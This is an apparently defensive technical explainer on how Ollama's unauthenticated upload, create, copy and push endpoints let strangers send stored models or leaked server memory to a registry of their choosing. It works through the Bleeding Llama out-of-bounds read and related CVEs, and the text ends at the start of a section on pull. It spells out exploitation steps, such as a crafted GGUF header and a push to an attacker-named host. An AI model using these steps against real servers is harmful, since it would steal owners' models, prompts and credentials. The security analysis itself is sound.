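# Unauthenticated model-management APIs on self-hosted inference servers: how upload, create and push endpoints leak data, and how to restrict them

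## What model-management endpoints do on a self-hosted inference server

An inference server is a program that loads a trained AI model into memory and answers requests to run it. The server is self-hosted when people run it on hardware they control. Other software, such as a chat window or a code editor, reaches the server through its API, a set of addresses called endpoints that each accept one kind of request. Inference endpoints run a model on a prompt and return the text it generates. Management endpoints accept uploaded files, build models from them, copy and delete models, and exchange models with other machines over a network.

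Ollama, open-source software from a company of the same name, is the most widely used server of this kind. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), a July post by its founders announcing an $88 million investment, reports that it serves 8.9 million developers and that 85% of the Fortune 500 use it. These self-reported figures combine people who run models on their own machines with customers of Ollama's cloud service, so they don't show how many self-hosted servers there are.

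The founders offer three reasons for running a model yourself: nobody can take away a model on your own disk and you can change it as you like, you aren't billed for each word it produces, and the data never has to leave the machine. But people give a private server prompts and documents that they would hesitate to send to an outside company, so a leak from it can be worse than a leak of ordinary chatbot traffic.

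Many of these servers have a single user on the same laptop, but others serve a whole institution. For example, the University of Stavanger (UiS) in Norway offers Ollama to its users over the network, and its sample code sends an API key with each request.

### The endpoints of Ollama's API

Ollama publishes a formal specification of its API. The table sorts the main endpoints in the November 2026 version by what they do. The last column applies to models stored on the server's own disk.

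| Group | Endpoint | What goes in | What changes on the server | Outbound connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | `POST /api/generate` | Model name, prompt, optional images and settings | The model loads into memory | No |
| Inference | `POST /api/chat` | Model name, message history, optional tool definitions | The model loads into memory | No |
| Inference | `POST /api/embed` | Model name, one or more texts to turn into vectors | The model loads into memory | No |
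| Information | `GET /api/tags` | Nothing | Nothing; the reply lists the available models | No |
| Information | `POST /api/show` | Model name | Nothing; the reply describes one model | No |
| Information | `GET /api/ps` | Nothing | Nothing; the reply lists the models now in memory | No |
| Information | `GET /api/version` | Nothing | Nothing; the reply gives Ollama's version number | No |
| Management | `HEAD /api/blobs/{digest}` | The hash of a file | Nothing; the reply shows whether the server has the file | No |
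| Management | `POST /api/blobs/{digest}` | A file and its hash | A new file on disk | No |
| Management | `POST /api/create` | New model name, plus an existing model or the hashes of uploaded files | A new model | No, if the sources are already on the server |
| Management | `POST /api/copy` | Existing name, new name | The model gets a second name | No |
| Management | `DELETE /api/delete` | Model name | The model and its data disappear | No |
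| Management | `POST /api/pull` | Model name | A downloaded model | Yes, to a registry |
| Management | `POST /api/push` | Model name | Nothing | Yes, to a registry |

The groups in the table overlap somewhat. An inference request with an empty prompt loads the model into memory without running inference. The model stays there for five minutes by default, and the same request with that time set to zero unloads it. A caller who can only send inference requests can therefore partly control what occupies the server's memory.

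Inference can also open an outbound connection. A local Ollama server can pass requests to cloud models, which run on Ollama's machines. *Authentication*, an Ollama help page from May 2026, gives the example of a generate request to the local server that names a cloud model. The local server forwards the prompt to ollama.com with the owner's credentials. An operator who sees traffic only to inference endpoints therefore can't conclude that every prompt was processed locally.

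The information endpoints change nothing, but they reveal a fair amount. The tags endpoint returns the name, size and hash of every model and, for a remote model, the address of the machine that runs it. Ollama's *API*, the 2025 reference manual for version 0.9.0, lists the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to a model) as part of what the show endpoint returns. Its sample reply also contains a file path with the account name of the person whose computer produced the reply. The current specification has no field for the system prompt in this reply, but a program can return more than its specification lists, so an owner who is concerned should check what their own version sends.

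The table is not complete. *server* (2026), the documentation of the code behind a May test release of Ollama, also lists functions for signing the server out of its account, reporting which account it uses, and experimental web search and web page retrieval. A filter that blocks endpoints by name would have to be updated for each such addition, which is a reason to list the allowed endpoints instead.

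### How the server stores and names a model

GGUF, a common model format, stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with a header that describes them. Owners often quantize a model before they use it, which means storing the weights at lower precision. Quantized models run faster and use less memory but lose some accuracy, according to Ollama's *Importing a Model*. In the sample output in *API*, quantization shrinks the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from 6.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 2.0 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per weight.

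In May 2026, Ollama still told users to let the server quantize a model while building it. Its current guide says the server does not quantize GGUF files on import and refers owners to a separate tool from llama.cpp, another open-source project. The create endpoint still has a quantization-level field, which now applies to imports in other formats.

The server stores each file on disk as a blob, identified by the SHA-256 hash of its content. The hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Each model has a small manifest file that lists its blobs, which Ollama also calls layers. Two models can share layers. When someone builds a variant of Llama 3.2 with a new system prompt, the status messages in *API* show the server reusing five existing layers, writing two new ones and then writing a manifest. The variant takes almost no extra space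 because the server reuses the large weights file.

The same messages show that the system prompt gets its own layer, so it is part of the model just as the weights are. A create request can also embed a chat history. Someone who obtains a complete model from a company's server may get the company's instructions to it, and perhaps sample conversations, along with the weights.

A registry is a server that stores manifests and blobs and exchanges them with inference servers. Ollama runs one, where most users get their models, but other people can run registries as well. That is why a full model name has four parts, which Ollama calls host, namespace, model and tag:

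- The host is the registry's network name. The default is `registry.ollama.ai`.
- The namespace is usually the user or organisation that published the model. The default is `library`.
- The model is the name proper, such as `gemma4`.
- The tag picks out a version or size. The default is `latest`.

People rarely type all four parts of a model name. The server expands the short name `gemma4` to `registry.ollama.ai/library/gemma4:latest`. The full name also determines where a push sends the model. According to Ollama's reference page, a push request contains the model name, a switch that permits insecure connections and a switch for progress messages, but no separate field for the destination. The host in the name can be any registry, including one that an attacker runs.

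### From an uploaded file to a published model

Suppose a small research group has tuned a translation model, saved it as a GGUF file on a workstation, and wants to let other people download it. The group's Ollama server runs on a different machine. Most people would type a few commands into Ollama's command-line program, which carries out each one by sending requests to endpoints in the table.

The first step is the upload. The workstation computes the file's hash and can check whether the server already has a blob with that hash, which avoids sending several gigabytes twice. If the server doesn't have it, the workstation sends the file. The server then computes the hash of the received file and rejects the upload if the two hashes differ. This check catches damaged transfers but doesn't establish who sent the file, since anyone can compute the hash of a file they have made. Ollama's specification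 describes the upload only as a stream of bytes and doesn't state that the file must be a model at this point.

The group then sends a create request, which names the new model and identifies the uploaded file by its hash. The same request can include a system prompt or a prompt template. The server reads the file as a model and returns status messages, starting with "parsing GGUF", then a note that it is using the existing layer, and finally "writing manifest" and "success". The model now appears in the server's list and responds to prompts like any other. A group that only wanted to use the model locally would need no further requests.

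To publish a model, users first need an account on ollama.com, and they must add their server's public key to it so that the registry can recognise the server. The model's namespace must also match their username, so they send a copy request that gives the model a second name with the username in front. This is the ordinary purpose of the copy endpoint in Ollama's publishing instructions, and it is harmless.

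The last step is the push request. The server looks up the manifest for that name, uploads the layers to the registry and then sends the manifest. Other people can then pull the model. Their servers fetch the manifest, download the layers it lists, check each hash and write the manifest to disk.

Only the upload in the first step moved the model through the workstation. The push request is a line of text with a name in it, and the server sends the gigabytes of model data directly to the registry. The sender of the request therefore doesn't need a fast connection, room to store the model, or even a copy of it. This design is sensible for the research group, since nobody wants to download a large model to a laptop just to upload it again. But a monitor that covers only the traffic between the server and its callers would record very little when a model leaves.

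### Where a login is needed

The group had to identify itself to the registry but never to its own server. Ollama states that the local API "does not require authentication", and the specification lists no credentials for the API as a whole.

Ollama requires a login to run cloud models, publish models on ollama.com or download private models. After the owner signs the server in once, it authenticates automatically when a request requires it. A program that contacts ollama.com directly uses an API key instead. These keys do not expire, so a leaked key works until its owner revokes it.

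All of these checks protect ollama.com, where they determine which account to charge and whose name to put on a model. They don't protect the self-hosted server from people who can reach it. If anything, signing in increases the risk, because the server presents its own credentials without authenticating the caller. Anyone who can reach the port of a signed-in server can run cloud models on the owner's account. If the owner has registered the server's key for publishing, that person's push requests are also authenticated with the key.

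Ollama's specification defines a scheme for API keys, and two requests always require a key. Both go to ollama.com to retrieve an account's cloud usage and remaining credit. But a client can delete every model on the local server without a key.

The API's lack of a login makes sense given its default address, which Ollama gives as port 11434 on `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. If only programs on the same machine can connect, a password adds little, since someone who can run programs there can usually do plenty of damage already. The lack of a login was also part of the appeal. In their July post, Ollama's founders described running an open model as "no permission, API key, or expensive server hardware required". That design is reasonable for one person on one laptop, and it is probably why so many people managed to run a model at all.

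Serving chat and model management on the same port becomes a poor design once the server has a second user. In *server*, the functions for chat, uploads, create, delete, pull and push all belong to the same server object and answer on the same port by default. An owner who opens that port so that colleagues can query a model also lets them replace the model, delete it or send it to another machine. The API has no credential that would allow colleagues to query models without also allowing them to manage the files.

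## How a push request sends a stored model to a server the caller chooses

Push is the only documented request in Ollama's API that sends a stored model off the machine. A caller can check whether the server has a particular blob, but no endpoint returns it. Someone who wants the weights and can't read the server's disk therefore has to make the server push them to another server.

### How the server finds the destination

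In *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the data security company Cyera traced a push through Ollama's code. Cyera found that the server first checks whether it has a model with the requested name. If it does, the server derives an address from that name and uploads the model there.

In the source code of version 0.5.13, Ollama treats anything before "://" in a model's name as the protocol, defaulting to HTTPS, and splits the rest at the slashes. If there are three parts, the first is the host; otherwise the server uses Ollama's own registry. The server joins the protocol and host to form the destination address. It checks that the name is well formed before it looks for the manifest, but this part of the code doesn't compare the host with a list of approved registries.

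A model's name can contain any host so that organizations can use their own registries. If the research group's university runs a registry at `models.example.org`, the group can name its model `models.example.org/lab/translator`, push it, and share it with colleagues without anyone opening an account on ollama.com. But the create and copy endpoints let any caller choose a model's name, so a stranger who can reach the port can also pick any host the server can connect to. Cyera found no check that stops a caller from giving a newly built model a name that starts with a web address.

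The upload follows the same pattern as an upload to a software container registry. The client opens an upload session, and the registry replies with the address where the client should send the data, according to Docker's *Initiate blob upload or attempt cross-repository blob mount*. In principle that address can belong to another machine, so the data could go to a different server from the registry the caller chose. huntr's *ollama / ollama*, a bug bounty site's list of reports, includes a March 2026 entry about redirects during blob uploads, with the status "pending".

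An attacker may also care more about making the server open a connection than about getting the model. A January 2026 entry on the same list is about using pull and push to probe a server's internal network. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. The site marked the entry as a duplicate, so someone else had probably noticed the same problem.

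### The confused deputy

Stealing a model this way requires no software bug, because each step works as designed.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. The textbook example is a compiler that is allowed to write to a billing file its users may not modify. If a user names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the bills.

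In a push, the caller chooses the destination, and the server supplies the data and the network access. The network access can matter as much as the data. An inference server is usually allowed to open outbound connections because it needs them to download models. An attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop may be unable to send 40 gigabytes out of the company from it without setting off an alarm, but if the laptop can reach the inference server, a short request makes the server send the data instead.

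A stranger's push request can look exactly like the owner's, so better checks on files or names don't solve this problem. The server would have to authenticate the caller and check that they may export models, or else accept only destinations the owner has approved. Ollama's local API does not authenticate callers, and it has no documented setting that limits where a push can go.

### What the option for insecure connections changes

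Ollama's *Push model* describes a switch that allows publishing over insecure connections. Without it, the server expects HTTPS, which encrypts the transfer and verifies that the registry holds a valid certificate for its name. The source code includes an error, "insecure protocol http", for unencrypted requests made without the switch. The switch is meant for people who push to their own registry during development and don't want to set up a certificate.

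The switch only saves a thief the small chore of getting a certificate, which is free and takes minutes. A registry built to receive stolen models can therefore use HTTPS like any other. The certificate lets the server confirm that it has reached the host in the model's name, but not that the host should have the model. Encryption also prevents the owner's network monitor from reading what leaves. Removing the switch would protect honest users from eavesdroppers but would barely slow a theft.

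The insecure option is more useful as a warning sign. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes attackers who put web addresses in the name field of pull requests. It advises operators to detect and block requests that combine such an address with the insecure option, and to watch push requests for unauthorised use.

### Which identity the server presents

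When a registry requires a login, the server authenticates with its own identity, not that of the person who requested the push. Ollama 0.9.0 signs authentication requests with a private key stored in the home directory of the account that runs the server. The private key stays on the machine, but the server sends the matching public key with each signature.

If the owner has registered that key with ollama.com, a stranger's push there must go into the owner's namespace, so the stranger can't send the model directly to their own account. But if the model becomes public there, anyone can pull it, including the stranger. A stranger could also replace a model the owner has already published, and people who trust the owner would then download the replacement.

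Ollama requires a sign-in for publishing, but a thief can avoid it by pushing to another registry that accepts uploads without a login. A registry that requires a login directs the client to an authorisation service. In the general scheme Docker describes, the client gets a token there and repeats its original request with the token attached. The code for Ollama 0.9.0 defines only one key, so the operator of another registry that asks for a signature would presumably see the same public key as ollama.com, and could later use it to recognise the server.

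Ollama's version of this exchange had a flaw, CVE-2025-51471, which became public in July 2025. A malicious registry could direct the server to an authorisation service on someone else's domain, and the server didn't check that the two domains matched. The fix adds that check. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-51471*, an AI-generated summary of the flaw, attackers could obtain a victim's tokens for `registry.ollama.ai`, then download the victim's private models and, if the account had write access, publish under the victim's name.

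The flaw's severity score of 6.9 out of 10 is based on an attacker having to trick a user into pulling a model from the malicious registry. The score is probably too low for exposed servers without a login, because the attacker can send the pull request directly. OSV's *CVE-2025-51471* (2025) lists only version 0.6.7 as vulnerable, while Mend.io's *CVE-2025-51471* (2025) lists every release before 0.14.3. The wider range is the safer assumption, because OSV's record may name only the version that the discoverers tested.

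### Oligo's 2024 study and the dispute over model theft

The security company Oligo reported the theft problem and five other findings to Ollama's maintainers on 18 May 2024. Within three days the maintainers confirmed four of the six, which later received CVE numbers. They disputed the other two, which Oligo called model theft and model poisoning. Oligo published the details that October in *More Models, More ProbLLMs*.

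| Finding | Endpoint | Effect | Versions, according to Oligo | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-39719 | Create | Error messages reveal whether a file exists | Not fixed as of 0.3.14 | Confirmed |
| CVE-2024-39720 | Create | A malformed file crashes the server | Up to 0.1.45 | Confirmed |
| CVE-2024-39721 | Create | A request that never finishes ties up the processor | Up to 0.1.33 | Confirmed |
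| CVE-2024-39722 | Push | Error messages reveal whether a file exists | Up to 0.1.45 | Confirmed |
| Model poisoning | Pull | The server downloads a model from an untrusted source | Up to 0.1.34 | Disputed |
| Model theft | Push | The server sends a model to an untrusted destination | Up to 0.1.34 | Disputed |

Oligo's summary lists 0.1.47 as the release that fixed all four confirmed flaws, but its detailed entries list 0.1.46 for two of them and show CVE-2024-39719 as still open in 0.3.14.

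CVE-2024-39722 is a bug in the push endpoint. The server uses a model's name to determine both where to send the model and where to find its manifest on the server's own disk. In the affected versions, a caller could supply a name that led outside the model folder, and the error message showed whether the resulting path existed. The caller couldn't read the file, but knowing which files exist helps an attacker work out what software a machine runs and which accounts it has. The path in Oligo's sample reply is in the home directory of `root`, the administrator account, which suggests that the server was running with full privileges.

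By version 0.5.13, the server validated a model name before turning it into a file path, and returned only a general "does not exist" error for an invalid one. Rejecting names that point outside the model folder closes the file-existence leak, but it doesn't prevent model theft, because a name that includes an attacker's registry is still valid.

The theft finding concerned this intended behaviour. Oligo wrote that a single HTTP request could send any stored model to a third party. That may be slightly too simple, because in Cyera's account the server first looks for a model stored under the full name, including the destination. A model with an ordinary name would first need a second name that includes the destination. Adding one is no real obstacle, but it can leave a trace. In Ollama 0.5.13, a function that shortens model names omits the host only if it is the default, so an unfamiliar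 host at the start of a model's name is worth investigating.

The maintainers replied that they recommend filtering which endpoints end users can reach. Oligo objected that many people deploy Ollama in its default configuration and don't know they should do this. Push worked as designed, so there was no faulty code to correct. But the design was safe only if operators filtered the endpoints, and according to Oligo, the documentation didn't tell them to.

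Because of the dispute, the model theft finding has no CVE. Many security scanners check a program's version number against a list of CVEs, so they can report a fully updated server as clean even though anyone who can reach its port can push its models to a server they choose.

### Whether newer releases still behave this way

Oligo's table lists the theft problem as affecting Ollama "up to 0.1.34". That was the latest release when Oligo did its work, so the entry probably doesn't mean that the next release fixed the problem. Later reports rely on the same behaviour. In February 2026, *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for exposed systems, still listed push as a way to steal weights. Cyera's memory leak, published that May, gets data out of the server through a push to a host in the model's name. So does a flaw in "18.1 and previous", presumably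 0.18.1, which a user reported in VulDB's *Ollama 18.1 and previous Server-Side Request Forgery*.

The evidence for the most recent versions is less direct. OSV's *CVE-2026-85180* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.30.0 to 0.33.2 that involves downloads from an attacker-controlled registry, so those versions could still contact outside registries, at least for a pull. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists 0.40.17 as the current version on 21 November. The notes from 0.40.13 onwards mention no change to push, and the current reference page mentions no restriction on the destination.

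Given this evidence, releases from 0.40 on probably still send a model to whatever host its name contains, but release notes can leave out changes, and none of these sources tests a push in 0.40. An owner can check their own version by pushing a very small model to a registry they control. Until then, it is safer to assume that the server will send a model to any host included in its name.

### What is worth stealing

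Many models on self-hosted servers are copies of public ones. Anyone can download Llama 3.3 from Ollama's registry, so there is little reason to steal it from a company's server. If a server holds only unmodified public models, a stranger who pushes one elsewhere uses some of the owner's bandwidth but obtains nothing confidential.

Fine-tuned models are different because the owner has trained them further on their own data. LeakIX found proprietary fine-tuned models on exposed servers and described them as the product of months of training work. A competitor who obtains the weights gets the result of that work without paying for the data or the computing time. The loss is also permanent, because the owner can't disable a copy on someone else's machine the way they can replace a stolen password. A model trained on confidential documents can also sometimes reproduce passages from them, which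 the thief can try to extract.

A push also sends the system prompt and any sample conversations stored with the model. These may describe internal procedures, and owners sometimes put passwords or API keys in them. Even a public model can therefore be worth taking if its owner has added private instructions, although the show endpoint may reveal the system prompt without a push.

The flaw Cyera found lets an attacker copy parts of the server's memory, which can include users' prompts, into a new model file. Pushing that file can leak the prompts even if the server holds only public models.

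### How long a theft takes

The size of the files gives less protection than one might expect. File sizes are usually in bytes and network speeds in bits, with eight bits to a byte, so the transfer time in seconds is

time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

A 40 GB model is 320 billion bits, so sending it at 1 Gbit/s takes 320 seconds. A 5 GB model at 100 Mbit/s takes 400 seconds. LeakIX reports an exposed server on which Llama 3.3 occupied 42 GB of graphics memory, so 40 GB is a realistic size for a large model. It also found servers with more than 30 models and hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The last row of the table uses 300 GB to represent these servers.

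| Data to send | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 33 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 40 GB | 4 hours 27 minutes | 53 minutes | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| 300 GB | 33 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

These are minimum times, which assume that the transfer uses the whole connection and that the receiving registry can keep up. They depend on the server's upload speed, which on many home connections is far below the advertised download speed. Uploading a large model from a home computer may therefore take hours, and the owner might notice the slow connection. Servers in data centres usually have much faster links, and LeakIX found many of the exposed servers at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Hetzner.

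On such a link, a large model can be copied out before anyone reads the first alert. Limiting requests per minute wouldn't help either, because a single push request can send the whole model.

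## How an upload and a create request can copy server memory into a model file

Bleeding Llama is Cyera's name for CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in how Ollama built models from uploaded files. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), lists every release before 0.17.1 as affected. An attacker uploads a file that declares more data than it contains, then requests a model created from it. When the server converts the file, it reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. The attacker then has the server push that model to a host they chose. None of the three requests requires a login.

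### The missing check

A GGUF file starts with a header and a list of tensors, the grids of numbers that make up a model's weights. The list gives each tensor's name, shape, number format and offset, which determines where in the file the tensor's numbers begin.

To work out how many numbers (elements) a tensor has, Ollama multiplies the dimensions of its shape, so a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor has 27. But whoever made the file also wrote the shape, and they can declare far more numbers than the file contains. A safe program therefore checks that every tensor fits inside the file:

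offset + elements × bytes per element ≤ file size

Before version 0.17.1, Ollama converted tensors without this check.

Suppose a tensor's data starts at byte 500 and consists of 1,000 two-byte numbers, so the file is 2,500 bytes long, but the header declares 1,000,000 numbers. The declared data would end at byte 500 + 2,000,000 = 2,000,500, well past the end of the file, so a server that makes the check rejects it. A server that doesn't make the check will process 2,000,000 bytes, although the file supplied only 2,000. The other 1,998,000 bytes come from elsewhere in memory.

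### From the server's memory to the new model

Cyera found that the server converted a model only if it was a GGUF file and the caller asked for a number format different from its current one, so an ordinary import didn't trigger the flaw.

In Ollama's source code from before the fix, the server goes to the tensor's offset and tries to read as many bytes as the header declares. The file ends early, but the read function treats the end of a file as a normal place to stop and returns the 2,000 bytes without an error. The server then passes the short buffer and the count from the header to the conversion step. It could have caught the problem before this step by comparing the amount it received with the amount it expected.

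The conversion step turns each number into a 32-bit number and then into the requested format, repeating this for the count given in the header. After 1,000 numbers it reaches the end of the buffer and continues into the neighbouring part of the heap, the area of memory where a program keeps much of its working data. It treats the bytes there as more numbers, and they can include the text of other people's requests.

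Quantization usually discards detail, which would garble any text among the numbers. But Cyera used a lossless conversion, so it could recover the original bytes. The server writes the converted numbers to disk as the new model's weights.

The attacker only needs the server to push this model out, not run it, so the file can be much smaller than a real model. With a million declared numbers, it is only a few megabytes, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can send in under a second. An alarm for unusually large uploads would probably miss it.

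### How this can happen in Go

Ollama's server is written mostly in Go, a memory-safe language. Go normally checks for reads past the end of a list and stops the program with an error. C and C++ leave that check to the programmer, so reading into neighbouring memory is a typical flaw in programs written in those languages.

Go's `unsafe` package lets programmers work with raw memory without the usual protections. According to Cyera, the flaw was in the one place where Ollama used the package.

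If the file's numbers were already in 32-bit format, the old code took the list's length from the header and used `unsafe.Slice` to treat the buffer as a list of that many 32-bit numbers. Go's bounds checks didn't prevent reads past the buffer, because they used this false length. For other formats, the server passed the buffer and the count to a conversion function. For 16-bit numbers, that function called C code that read as many numbers as the count specified.

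A server written in a memory-safe language can therefore have the same flaws as one written in C if it passes model files to C code. Many local AI products rely on llama.cpp, whose core manages memory manually. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in that layer.

### What Cyera recovered

Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server running Llama 3.1 while three people used it from their own machines. The file the attacker received contained user prompts, system prompts from other models, and environment variables from the server's machine.

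Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and people often store API keys and passwords in them. The server inherits variables from whatever started it, whether or not it needs them. NewMaxx (2026) points out in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that the leak can therefore expose secrets unrelated to Ollama.

Cyera says attackers could leak "the entire Ollama process memory", which is probably an upper limit on what they could collect over many attempts. Each read starts wherever the buffer is in memory, so the result depends on what is stored after it at that moment. A read that goes too far can also crash the server. But an attacker who needs no login can keep trying, and each attempt may capture different conversations.

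The leak matters more when coding agents use the server, because an agent opens files and runs commands by itself, then sends the results to the model. Cyera warns that the leak exposes file contents and tool outputs when agents such as Claude Code use Ollama. These can include source code and credentials that no one deliberately put in a prompt.

Ollama had made this setup easier shortly before it fixed the flaw. Renovate's *fix(deps): update module github.com/ollama/ollama to v0.17.1 [security]* (2026), an automated proposal to update one project's copy of Ollama, reproduces release notes showing that version 0.15.0 added a command to connect Ollama's models to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Droid without separate configuration. Releases from 0.15.0 to 0.17.0 had both this command and the flaw. NewMaxx notes that Claude Code installations that don't send requests through Ollama were not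 affected.

### Whether the two CVEs describe one flaw

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on the same conversion code before Cyera's report appeared. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (VU#518910, 2026) describes CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown found through AI-assisted research.

CERT/CC says three causes combine to produce the leak. The server uses the element count in the header without checking it, `unsafe.Slice` lets it read beyond the real data, and push can send the result to an attacker's server. Counting push as a cause is sensible, because even after the memory error is fixed, push could still send out data exposed by another bug.

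The official records differ in several ways, as the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) shows:

| | CVE-2026-7482 | CVE-2026-5757 |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Cyera | Jeremy Brown |
| Code described in the discoverer's report or CERT/CC's note | Conversion from 16-bit numbers | `unsafe.Slice`, used for 32-bit numbers |
| Weaknesses listed | Out-of-bounds read | Out-of-bounds read, use after free, missing authentication |
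| Versions listed as affected | All before 0.17.1 | 0.13.5 |
| Fixed version listed | 0.17.1 | None |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.1 | 7.5 |

Despite these differences, the two CVEs very probably describe one flaw. Cyera's report covers one case and CERT/CC's note the other, but in the old source code both cases are a few lines apart in the same function and use the same unchecked count.

If the declared data fits inside the file, the buffer contains every number that the conversion step will read. According to the record for CVE-2026-7482, version 0.17.1 compares each tensor's offset and size with the file size and checks the length before the unsafe read. These checks should stop the memory leak in both reports.

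Some doubt remains because CERT/CC also says that an attacker can write to heap memory, and the record for CVE-2026-5757 lists "use after free", where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Neither document explains how these would happen. The old function clearly reads past the buffer but contains no obvious write past one. CERT/CC may just mean that the server writes the leaked data into a new model.

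In May, NewMaxx considered the relationship between the two CVEs unresolved. OffSeq's vulnerability listing, *CVE-2026-5757*, still showed no fixed version in November. But CERT/CC had been unable to reach Ollama, so the missing version number is weak evidence that the flaw remained after the update. Ollama has also stopped quantizing GGUF files on import, so newer releases should lack this route to the flawed code.

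It is less certain which release first had the flaw. Ollama's commit history shows that the developers moved the conversion logic into Go in May 2025. Earlier releases may not have this exact flaw, although the official vulnerability record lists them as affected. They have other known flaws, so this is no reason to keep using them.

### A fix without a security notice

Cyera's timeline, together with the other records, shows how long it took for users to hear about a flaw that Ollama had already fixed.

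| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 9 February | CERT/CC notifies Ollama of Brown's finding |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a proposed fix, Cyera confirms that it works, and version 0.17.1 comes out |
| 26 February | Cyera warns Ollama that users won't know the update is urgent |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a CVE from MITRE, the organization that runs the CVE programme |
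| 22 April | CERT/CC publishes its note |
| 26 April | Cyera, still without a CVE, turns to Echo, another organization that can assign them |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 1 May | The CVE becomes public, according to Cyera; the official record gives 4 May |
| 26 June | The official record for CVE-2026-5757 becomes public |

Ollama produced the fix reasonably quickly, in just over three weeks, but the release notes for 0.17.1 don't mention a security fix. They list six changes, including support for Nemotron models and better memory use on one of Ollama's engines. Ollama had also asked Cyera to apply for the CVE.

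The code change was public, under the title "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", so an attacker who read it could work out what the old version failed to check. Owners who read only the release notes had no reason to update quickly. Even CERT/CC wrote on 22 April that a patch was "not yet available", eight weeks after the release that probably fixed the flaw.

Scanners that rely on published CVEs couldn't flag the flaw until its CVE record was published, 68 days after the release. Four days later, on 8 May, Renovate proposed an update for a project still using Ollama 0.3.6 and marked it as a security update.

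Updating doesn't undo an earlier leak. Cyera advises owners whose servers were accessible from the internet to assume secrets in memory may have leaked, and to replace API keys, tokens and other credentials. According to NewMaxx, the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the server's log, so a clean log is not good evidence that the server wasn't attacked. Network or proxy records are more useful because they can show pushes to unfamiliar hosts.

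### Why the severity scores differ

News reports and advisories give CVE-2026-7482 scores of 8.8, 9.1 and 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Two of these scores come from the same official record, which lists 9.1 under CVSS version 3.1 and 8.8 under version 4.0.

Both scores treat the flaw as one that an attacker can exploit over the network, without a login or help from a user, to expose data and crash the server but not to change data. The two versions weight these facts differently, so the flaw is critical (9.0 or higher) under one and high under the other. One copy of Cyera's advisory has 9.1 in its heading and 8.8 in the table below, and labels both as critical.

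SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* gives the highest score, 9.3, which matches neither score in the official record. CVSS version 4.0 gives 9.3 when an attacker can also change the server's data, so the score may come from an assessment that assumed this.

The score depends more on how seriously the assessor takes the risk of a crash. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* gives a score of 9.1, which assumes a high impact on availability, but its written explanation describes that impact as low. Under CVSS version 3.1, a low impact would give 8.2, and no impact 7.5.

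The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored CVE-2026-5757 at 7.5, assuming it doesn't affect availability. The two CVEs' scores differ only because of the estimated risk of a crash. Both scores assume the same high impact on confidentiality, so the lower score doesn't mean CVE-2026-5757 is a milder leak.

### What a login would have changed

Requiring a login would not have removed the bug. On a company server, any employee with full access to the API, or anyone with a stolen key, could still have uploaded a malicious file and read what the legal department had asked the model.

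But a login would have kept out everyone without credentials, and Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet. As a rough measure of the difference, the CVSS 3.1 score would have fallen from 9.1 to 8.1 if the attack had required an ordinary account, and to 6.5 if it had required administrator rights.

That larger drop is a good argument for separate permissions. Most employees need to chat with a model, but few need to create one. If only administrators could use the management endpoints, an ordinary user couldn't upload the file, start the conversion or push the result.

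The record for CVE-2026-7482 recommends several measures for owners who can't update immediately. They can make the server listen only on a trusted network interface, or require a login for create and push through a reverse proxy, a separate server that checks requests before forwarding them. They can also restrict outbound connections. An attacker might still get the server to copy its memory into a model, but the file would stay on the server's disk. CERT/CC advises owners to restrict or disable uploads, which stops the attack at its first step.

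These measures are still useful after the update, because people keep finding similar flaws in programs that read model files. *CVE-2026-65315 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another missing check in Ollama's GGUF parser. The server reserves memory based on lengths and counts in the file without checking them against the amount of data left, so an uploaded file smaller than one kilobyte can crash it.

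SecWest's conference talk *AI Security at Scale* covers similar failures beyond Ollama, in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and other software. In these cases, each field in a model file can be valid by itself while the combination leads to an unsafe memory access.

Requiring a login on the management endpoints limits who can exploit flaws that developers haven't found yet, which an update can't fix. In the weeks between Cyera's report and the public CVE, restricting those endpoints protected servers from strangers, even if their owners didn't know about the Bleeding Llama flaw.

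## How pull and create requests bring in foreign files and alter models

Pull and create requests can do damage by bringing in files from other machines and changing how the server's models behave. Like a push, a pull takes the registry's address from the model's name, so a request for `models.example.net/tools/helper` makes the server connect to `models.example.net` and download the files listed there.

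Ordinary users also rely on pulling models from other registries. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, works as a registry for Ollama, so an owner can pull a model from it instead of Ollama's own registry.

### Why a matching hash proves little

During a pull, the server checks each downloaded file against its hash in the manifest. If all the files match, the model becomes available to everyone who uses the server.

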